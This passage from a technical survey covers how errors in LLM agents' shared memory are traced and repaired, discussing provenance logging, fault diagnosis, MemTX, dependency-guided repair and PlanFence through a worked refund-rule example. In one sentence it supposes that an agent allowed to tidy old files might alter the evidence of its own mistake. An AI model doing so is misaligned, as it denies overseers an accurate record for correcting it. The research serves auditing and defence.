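None of the three links shows that a source justifies what an agent wrote. Wang and colleagues treat support as a separate relation, which someone has to judge by comparing the source with what the agent wrote. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it, and an agent can cite a true document for a claim that the document doesn't make.

### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

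To find the cause of a wrong answer, a developer works back from it, or starts at the original evidence and looks for the step that lost or changed it. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model can do this in *MemTrace*. They added logging to four memory systems, so that every run produced a graph of operations (such as extracting a fact, updating a record or searching) and the inputs and outputs of each one.

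They then collected 1,514 wrong answers to questions about long conversations and had people trace 160 failures to the earliest decisive fault. This is an operation that went wrong although everything before it was correct, and correcting it would have led to the right answer if all later steps had worked perfectly. Nobody reran the later steps. Deng and colleagues consider that too expensive, and a rerun could fail again for an unrelated reason.

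MemTrace uses the question and the correct answer to search for messages that probably contain the needed information, then follows the graph forward from them. The researchers compared it with giving a model the log as one long text, and with a variant called MemTrace-OBS, which removes the links and lets the model search the descriptions of the operations. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-5.4 identified the same faulty operation as the human annotators.

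| Memory system | Log as one text | Following links | Searching without links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten running memory | 0.0 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| Plain search of past messages | 52.5 | 65.8 | 87.5 |
| Mem0 | 5.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |
| EverMemOS | 17.5 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
| All four | 18.8 | 38.1 | 46.3 |

Even the best method was wrong more often than right. Surprisingly, the model did better overall without the links. Deng and colleagues attribute this to where the faults occurred. A search tends to go straight to operations near the end, which helps when the system failed to retrieve a record or misused it. Following links from the source works better when the system lost or altered the information early on, as Mem0 often did. But with only 40 failures per system, the difference on Mem0 is about two cases.

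GPT-5.4 benefited most from a detailed log that it could inspect piece by piece. The links mattered more for a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, which found 14.2 percent of the faulty operations by following them and 9.4 percent by searching. With GPT-5.4, following links took an average of about 1.9 million tokens and four minutes per failure, while searching took about 0.3 million tokens and one minute.

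On the three systems other than the running memory, the model found 44.2 percent of the faults by following links, and 58.3 percent when it was also given a description of the memory system and the messages that contained the evidence. A developer with a test set may have this extra information, but a user who gets a strange answer doesn't, and also lacks the correct answer that MemTrace requires to start.

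Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful when a developer combines many of them. Deng and colleagues used the traced faults to choose which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and after three rounds its score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1 to 66.7 percent. Rewriting prompts without the diagnoses lowered it to 44.7 percent. The diagnoses also revealed a fault in which an update kept a record's content but changed its date. An old fact would then look recent, and a reader with only the final record couldn't tell that the date had changed.

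### Listing what a wrong entry may have affected

Following an entry's links forward gives a list of what may depend on it. Extra links do less harm here than missing ones, since a person can inspect an unaffected file and leave it alone, but won't inspect a file that isn't on the list. A log of what agents read is therefore more useful for this purpose than their citations.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV so that both searches can pass through calls to a language model. Its graph records the prompt, the response, the model and its settings, and the tool that made the call. It links these to ordinary data and computing tasks, so a user can trace a decision back to its inputs or forward to later outputs. Developers add a short marker to each tool and a wrapper around the model, and the software then records the links as the agents work.

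Souza and colleagues demonstrate the system on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, sensors supply data to a physics simulation, which scores possible printer settings. An agent using GPT-4o chooses among them, and its choice becomes part of the context for the next layer. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The evaluation shows which questions the graph can answer but does not measure how often the answers are right.

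The list of possible effects can also be long. In the printer example, each decision feeds into the next, so in a 1,000-layer print, a search forward from a bad decision at layer 10 returns all 990 later layers. Some of those layers may be fine, because new sensor data may have led to a correction, but the links can't show which ones.

Shared stores have the same problem if agents read many entries at a time. Suppose every new entry comes from a call that read 20 entries chosen at random. Once 5 percent of the store traces back to a wrong entry, about 64 percent of new entries (1 − 0.95²⁰) will too. Soon the list of possibly affected entries includes nearly everything written recently, and someone has to narrow it by reading the entries or rerunning some of the steps.

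### Links from a summary to the original text

Provenance can also help an agent while it is answering. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, which keeps a conversation as unchangeable pages of about 1,000 tokens and writes short summaries that link to them. In the paper's example, a summarizer reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", and the user later asks whether a snack is safe. The summary no longer mentions the allergy, but the agent can follow its link to the original page, which does.

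For each question, a small model called the router decides whether the summaries are enough to answer it. If they aren't, TierMem opens the linked pages and, if needed, searches the others. The table shows the results on LoCoMo.

| What the agent could use | Correct answers | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | |
| Summaries, with pages when needed | 85.1% | 3,396, plus 584 for the router |
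| Original pages every time | 87.3% | 7,398 |

Zhu and colleagues report a 54.1 percent reduction in tokens compared with always reading the pages, but this leaves out the tokens the router itself reads. With those included, the reduction is 46 percent.

When TierMem found pages by keyword search instead of by following the links, its accuracy fell from 85.1 to 83.6 percent overall, and from 81.7 to 77.5 percent on the questions for which it opened pages. Most of its advantage over summaries alone therefore comes from keeping the original text. The links make the right page somewhat easier to find, and they also let a person check an answer, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

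TierMem follows a link only if the router detects that something is missing. The router identified 71.7 percent of the questions that needed the original text and missed the rest. It may be especially likely to miss a summary that is wrong but looks complete. A link shows which page the model summarized, but the summary can still be wrong. This limits the claim by Zhu and colleagues that the links prevent hallucinations by tying summaries to raw data.

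### How copying loses the record

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Data Provenance*, warned that copying and transforming databases typically destroys the record of where data came from. Agents constantly copy data too. When an agent copies a fact from an entry into its own notes, it usually leaves out the entry's identifier, so a later reader sees the fact with a new author and date. Ding and colleagues list preserving provenance among five rules that every change to an agent's stored state should follow.

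In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) use the term "provenance collapse" for cases where nobody can trace a retrieved memory to its origin. They tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service they built, by writing 50 chains of four memories: an observation, a hypothesis, a mitigation and a verification. Each memory after the first named the one before it as its source. Starting from the last memory in each chain, the test program reconstructed all 50 chains with the correct writers.

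This shows that the service keeps the links it receives. The test program supplied every link itself, so the result doesn't show whether agents would record their sources, or how often they would lose those sources when copying or summarizing information. The program also had to write more slowly, because in earlier runs the service refused some writes that came too fast, and the chains broke off at those points.

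MemClaw can move a memory from one agent to another, which replaces the agent named on the record. Margalit and colleagues count this change as evidence that the move worked. It is also a risk to provenance, because a reader will mistake the new holder for the writer unless the service keeps the old name elsewhere.

A store can also lose provenance by rejecting duplicates. In another test, MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 writes because they were too similar to existing ones. If a second source independently confirms a fact and the store rejects the duplicate, the claim keeps only its original support. Its provenance is then ab instead of ab + d, so withdrawing a would remove a claim that d still supports. A store can avoid this by adding the new source to the existing entry when it rejects the duplicate.

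### Why a source label can't settle what is true

*PROV-DM* describes provenance as information that people can use to assess the quality, reliability or trustworthiness of data. To assess an entry this way, a reader needs an accurate record of where it came from and must also know how reliable that source is.

Suppose every entry in a store carries the label "tool output" or "model statement", and 80 percent of each kind are true. If a tool output and a model statement contradict each other and exactly one is right, the labels give no reason to prefer either. Now suppose 95 percent of tool outputs and 65 percent of model statements are true. If errors are independent, the tool output is right in

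0.95 × 0.35 / (0.95 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.65) = 91 percent

of such conflicts. The labels are equally accurate in both stores, but only in the second do they help a reader choose. When Chen and colleagues marked the entries in a self-written store with their sources, the marks likewise helped only where they correlated with truth.

Somebody therefore has to check a sample of entries from each source against evidence outside the store. Results for one kind of fact may not hold for another. The planner in the sales-report example might get 95 of 100 lines right, so a rule of trusting the planner would mean accepting `customer_id` along with the rest. A record that the planner never opened the schema is more useful than the planner's name, because it shows which line to check. But an agent that did open the schema might have misread it or opened an old copy.

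A label can also be false, as when Li and colleagues marked a false copy as coming from an official register. Anyone who relies on the log must trust whoever keeps it. Wang and colleagues found no reported protection against later changes to records in the tracing systems they reviewed, so an agent with permission to tidy up old files might alter the evidence of its own mistake.

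## How can a wrong entry be withdrawn along with what was built on it?

Recorded links can show what a wrong entry may have affected, but someone still has to decide what to do with each item. AI researchers faced this problem in the 1970s with programs that reasoned from assumptions and sometimes had to drop one. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a system that stores each belief with its justifications, which name the beliefs the program inferred it from. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the system rechecks every belief that rested on it, directly or through other beliefs. A belief stays in if it has another valid justification, but two beliefs that support only each other go out.

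A justification can also require another belief to be out. This suits an entry such as "nobody has changed the schema", which should be withdrawn as soon as someone reports a change.

In Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), the program instead labels each belief with every set of assumptions that is enough to derive it. To withdraw an assumption, the program ignores the sets that contain it. The labels resemble the provenance expressions of Green and colleagues.

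These programs made every inference themselves, so they had a complete record of what each belief depended on. Agents rarely have such a record, and they may already have acted on a wrong entry.

### Repairing a wrong refund rule

Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days, but a support agent misreads the policy and changes the stored rule to 60 days. A customer, Ada, bought a coat and a kettle 45 days ago. By the time someone notices the mistake, the agents have produced four things that rely on the 60-day rule.

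| Item | What it rests on | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Customer summary: "Ada is owed a refund for her coat" | The rule and the order record | Quarantine it, then rebuild it |
| Plan to refund the coat on Friday | The summary | Cancel it and plan again |
| Email promising Ada the refund | The summary | Compensate for it |
| Decision to refund the kettle | The rule and the order record, or a photo showing that it arrived broken | Keep it and drop the link to the rule |

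The repair should start by hiding the wrong rule and everything that may depend on it, because another agent could carry out the plan during the repair. The agents can then restore the 30-day rule, rebuild the summary from that rule and the order record, and write a new plan from the new summary. If they rebuilt the plan first, they would base it on the old summary.

The kettle decision still stands because the shop refunds broken goods whatever their age. The email is harder to deal with because the shop can either apologize and withdraw the promise or honour it anyway, and the links don't show which is better. The shared store should also keep a record that the email went out, or the next agent won't understand why Ada expects money.

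### Repair by type in MemTX

MemTX, the system that Li and colleagues built to quarantine doubtful entries, automates part of this work. When someone withdraws an entry, it follows the recorded links forward and treats each item it reaches according to its type:

- It revokes beliefs permanently.
- It quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies until they can be rebuilt from the remaining sources.
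- It marks tool actions for compensation if the tool's effects are reversible, and otherwise logs them as leaked.

MemTX would quarantine Ada's summary and record her email in the log of leaked effects. It would also revoke the kettle decision, because its rule deactivates every recorded descendant without checking for other support. An agent would have to reach that decision again from the photo.

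Marking an action for compensation only records that someone should reverse it. MemTX also classifies each tool in advance as reversible or irreversible, which doesn't fit a refund that the shop can cancel only until the payment settles.

Li and colleagues state a more basic limit. MemTX never repairs a derivation that nobody recorded. If an agent copied "60 days" into a reply template without naming the rule as its source, the repair would leave the template unchanged. Their tests included a similar fault, in which agents copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All five models failed every such case with every system tested. GPT-5.5 hadn't declared where the copied text came from, so MemTX had no link to inspect.

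The evidence is stronger for recorded links. Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million states of a small version with four records and three simultaneous transactions, and found none in which a retraction left a recorded descendant active. Earlier checking had exposed a bug that left some descendants active when a transaction was aborted.

They then compared MemTX with eight other systems on 90 cases, 60 with a trap and 30 ordinary tasks. The strongest competitor was Cordon, which wraps tool calls in transactions and which Li and colleagues had extended to revoke descendants. With four of the models, MemTX completed 81 to 96 percent of the cases, 11 to 13 percentage points more than the extended Cordon. With GPT-5.5, the two were statistically tied, at 76 percent for MemTX and 78 percent for the extended Cordon.

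Following the links seems to matter more than sorting the results by type. Adding revocation to Cordon raised its success by 10 to 17 points, and removing revocation from MemTX lowered MemTX's by about 11. Removing repair by type changed the outcome of at most one case.

Withdrawing entries also proved easier than replacing them. MemTX failed six of 56 harder cases in a scripted run. In two of the six, which had long chains of derived entries, it withdrew every wrong entry, but nothing rebuilt the final belief within the allowed number of steps.

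MemTX took about as long as the other systems and used up to 14 percent more tokens on three of the models. Li and colleagues wrote the cases around the kinds of failure MemTX addresses and reimplemented most of its competitors, so the size of its lead may not carry over to other work.

### Repair that looks for other support

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, describe a method that would keep the kettle decision. It starts after an agent has given a wrong answer and something else has already identified the faulty entries. The repair has five stages:

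1. The program builds a graph from the agent's log, with arrows from each memory, user message and tool result to the steps that used it.
2. It follows the arrows forward from the faulty entries. A step that merely happened later doesn't count as affected.
3. It looks for independent support, and keeps any affected item that also rests on a source outside the affected part of the graph.
4. It plans the repair. The plan deletes the faulty entries, quarantines unsupported memories that still contain a fact from them, and selects the invalid steps that could have influenced the final answer.
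5. The agent repeats those steps in their original order, using the unaffected results as they were, and writes a new answer.

The third stage is lenient because it keeps any item with one sound source, even if that source supports only part of the item. Ada's summary rests partly on the correct order record, so this stage would keep the summary even though the order record doesn't entitle her to a refund. In provenance algebra, the stage treats "rule × order record" as "rule + order record".

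The same leniency probably affected the tests. In the main test, the method found support for 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined and quarantined none. The test therefore shows little about how well the method cleans up entries that agents derived from a wrong one.

That test had 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support in which a planted fault had made GPT-4o answer wrongly. After each repair, Wang and colleagues checked the new answer, then gave the user's last request to a fresh agent with the repaired memory. The published rates imply the following counts.

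| Repair | Right answer after repair | Still right when asked again | Sound memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Erase the whole memory | 61 | 49 | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 51 | 29 | 79% | 4.1 |
| Audit the memory for suspicious entries | 48 | 34 | 98% | 10.4 |
| Trace causes through the log, leave the memory alone | 91 | 60 | 99.7% | 4.7 |
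| Let a language model choose what to repair | 116 | 102 | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 128 | 94 | 100% | 5.7 |
| The same, but repeating nearly every step | 126 | 117 | 100% | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided repair fixed the most answers at first, but 34 of its 128 repaired answers were wrong when the question came up again. If only answers that stayed correct are counted, letting the language model choose did slightly better but needed about 70 percent more calls, and repeating nearly every step did best but needed four times as many calls as dependency-guided repair. Most of the repeat failures involved outdated entries, where 78 percent of the repaired answers went wrong again, perhaps because deleting an outdated value doesn't supply the current one.

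Without the support check, the method fixed 132 answers instead of 128, but it kept 98.6 percent of the sound memories instead of all of them and made 14 percent more calls.

On a second set of 50 tasks, most with several planted falsehoods, dependency-guided repair fixed 34, of which 32 stayed fixed. Tracing causes through the log fixed 27, of which 26 stayed fixed. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

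In both tests, Wang and colleagues identified the faulty entries for the methods. A deployed system would have to find them first, and MemTrace's results suggest that it would often fail.

### Entries that rest partly on the error

The system needs an option between deleting Ada's summary and keeping it unchanged. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) provides one in its safety condition. After a repair, every active belief must either never have depended on the withdrawn one, even indirectly, or have been derived again from justifications that exclude it.

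The order record alone therefore couldn't keep the summary active. Under their procedure, the system withdraws everything derived from the error, then looks for withdrawn items that still have at least one sound source. A model tries to rederive each one from its remaining sources. For Ada's summary, only the date of purchase should remain.

This step can also fail because the procedure gives the model the old claim along with the remaining sources. Like the models that Liu and Zhao tested, this one might approve "Ada is owed a refund" when the sources show only that she bought a coat.

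The condition is also about where a belief came from, so a false belief with an independent but mistaken source satisfies it. He and Yu prove that their procedure meets the condition, assuming that the recorded links are accurate and that someone can check the new justifications.

They also show why restoring the outside world isn't enough. In their example, a network fault leads an agent to believe that Database-3 has crashed, so it shuts the database down for replacement. If operators restart the database but leave the belief in the agent's memory, the agent shuts it down again. In a simulated cloud system, agents repeated such errors an average of 6.4 times per failure when the repair restored only the database, and 0.15 times when it also withdrew the belief. These averages come from a single recorded run, and He and Yu didn't keep the exact prompts or model settings, so they illustrate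 the problem but don't measure how much the method helps.

### Restoring the value that the error replaced

If the agent overwrote "30 days" with "60 days", withdrawing the new value leaves the shop without a rule. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, built a store called P-Mem that keeps each replaced value and links to it from the value that replaced it. When someone retracts the current value, P-Mem follows the link and restores the previous one. A second retraction restores the value before that.

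The test used 140 cases in which an agent had to track an object's location. The store first received the correct location, then a wrong update, and then a message that the update was a mistake. The message didn't repeat the correct location, so an agent could recover that location only if the store still had it.

P-Mem gave the correct location in every case where it had accepted the error, but in none when its old values were deleted. Both results mostly follow from the experiment's design, since the experimenters made sure that the correct location appeared only in those old values.

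Graphiti, which records the period when each fact was valid, still had the old location in every case but never gave it as the answer. It marks a replaced fact as no longer valid and has no operation to make it valid again, so it stored the retraction as one more fact. An agent reading a plain store of text records did much better, finding the right location 97.9 percent of the time when the retraction came straight after the error and 92.0 percent when 32 unrelated events came in between.

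P-Mem can restore an old value only if it recorded that the new value replaced the old one. In this test, each object's location had a fixed name, but in ordinary conversations a language model has to choose the names. When Qin and Lu used a larger model for this, it stored 20,141 facts under 18,050 names, so at most about 10 percent of the facts could have had a recorded predecessor. Some facts never change, but others had outdated versions that remained under slightly different names. If the shop's memory store has "return period: 30 days" and "refund window: 60 days" as separate facts, retracting the second won't restore the first.

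The previous value may also be wrong. If the shop moved to 14 days while the wrong rule was in place, going back one step restores an outdated rule. Restoring the rule also doesn't change the summary or the plan that agents based on the wrong one.

### Plans that outlive a corrected rule

Suppose someone corrects the refund rule but misses the plan based on it. On Friday, an agent reads the corrected rule and the old plan, and follows the plan. Chen, Wang and Brinton built PlanFence to catch this just before the agent acts (*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, 2026).

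In PlanFence, a plan includes the version identifiers of the entries it was based on. Before an action such as a payment, the system compares three versions of each relevant entry: the one the plan used, the one the acting agent has, and the current one, which it gets from the agent responsible for that entry. If they differ, the acting agent gets the current version and one chance to replan. If they still differ after that, PlanFence blocks the action.

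When someone withdraws the rule, MemTX has to find everything that depends on it, whereas PlanFence starts from a single action and traces back to what it depends on. PlanFence would stop Friday's refund even if nobody knew that the plan existed. But Ada's summary would stay in the store, where an agent could still use it in an email that the application hadn't listed as needing a check.

When one agent hands a plan to another, the record of which entries the plan was based on has to go with it. S-Bus, the server that logs what each agent reads, detected a changed requirement in all 30 trials where one session both made the plan and acted on it. When another agent inherited the plan, S-Bus detected the change in none of 30 trials, because the acting agent had read only the new requirement and its log matched the current version. When Chen and colleagues supplied the versions the plan was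 based on, S-Bus detected all 30. PlanFence detected 29, and the remaining trial timed out at start-up.

In another test, five live agents worked on 30 tasks, and a requirement was revised after the planning stage. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly, as did a system that kept the links in one central store. A version that only refreshed the agent's memory acted on the old plan every time, but it could not have done better because it refreshed the memory after the agent had chosen its action. Another version refreshed the memory before the agent chose, and the agent chose the right action in 28 of the 30 tasks. All 30 still failed, because an auditing agent with the old requirement undid the correct action.

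In replayed runs over an emulated mobile network, PlanFence added 143 to 237 milliseconds per action, regardless of how often entries changed. Announcing every change to every agent added 52 milliseconds when changes were rare and 1,196 milliseconds when they were frequent. Announcing changes is therefore the better choice when there is about one change per action or fewer.

Frequent changes can also use up PlanFence's single chance to replan. With two relevant changes per second and two seconds to replan, PlanFence blocked all 30 trials. It relies on the application to record the links and list the entries that matter, and it doesn't check whether a plan based on current entries is sensible.

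### Restoring a checkpoint and rerunning

Every method described so far needs a record of what depends on what, except restoring a single value, which needs only the order of the changes. A simpler repair is to return the whole store to a checkpoint, a copy saved before the error, and redo the later work.

| | Restore only | Restore and rerun | Selective repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it loses | All work since the checkpoint | Correct results that the rerun doesn't reproduce | Little correct work, but it may leave wrong entries |
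| What it costs | Almost no computation | A repeat of all the later work | Tracing, checking and a partial repeat |
| What it requires | A clean copy and the time of the error | The same, plus the original inputs and tools that are safe to run again | The identity of the wrong entry and accurate links |

Suppose the agents have written 200 entries since the refund rule went wrong, and ten of them depend on it. Restoring the checkpoint removes those ten along with 190 that were fine. A rerun replaces all 200, but if the model makes a new mistake in 1 percent of entries, it adds about two errors. Selective repair rewrites only the dependent entries, but if the log is missing the links to two of them, those two stay wrong. The better choice depends on whether the model or the links are more reliable.

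The best method also depends on how soon someone notices the wrong entry. After five minutes, restoring a checkpoint loses little work, is simpler, and doesn't rely on the links between entries. After two months, a rerun may be impossible because the order records and other inputs have also changed.

A checkpoint also has to cover every place where the error could be. Xiao and colleagues found that restoring an assistant's memory without its dialogue left part of the error's effect in place. In the Database-3 example, the belief was in a store that the restart didn't touch. A rerun can also repeat actions outside the system. For example, the agent may email Ada a second time unless the email tool recognizes the duplicate. Wang and colleagues therefore repeat such actions only if the tool can be reset or has a way to compensate.

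A system can also combine the approaches by deleting only the faulty entries and then repeating most of the work. In the 150-case test, this kept every sound memory and fixed the most answers, but it took 24 model calls per case. Even a thorough rerun won't remove every trace if the agent can relearn a deleted lesson from its old task records.

### What agent systems offer so far

Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on persistent agents and found that only 27 provide any kind of rollback, while 269 deal with retrieval. Those 27 cover three different operations: reversing a change to a stored fact, compensating for a task that stopped partway, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last the most important and the rarest.

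Some memory systems use checkpoints, an idea borrowed from operating systems. According to the survey, these systems don't link a checkpoint to the decisions that a bad entry influenced, so they can restore the memory but can't show which decisions need review. Benchmarks don't measure this either. AppWorld, for example, tests whether an agent's action was correct, but not whether someone could trace and undo a wrong one.

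MemTX, PlanFence and dependency-guided repair are newer than the survey and address part of this gap by connecting stored entries to the actions based on them. They have been tested mainly on constructed cases with simulated tools, and no test required a system to reverse a real payment or take back a real message.
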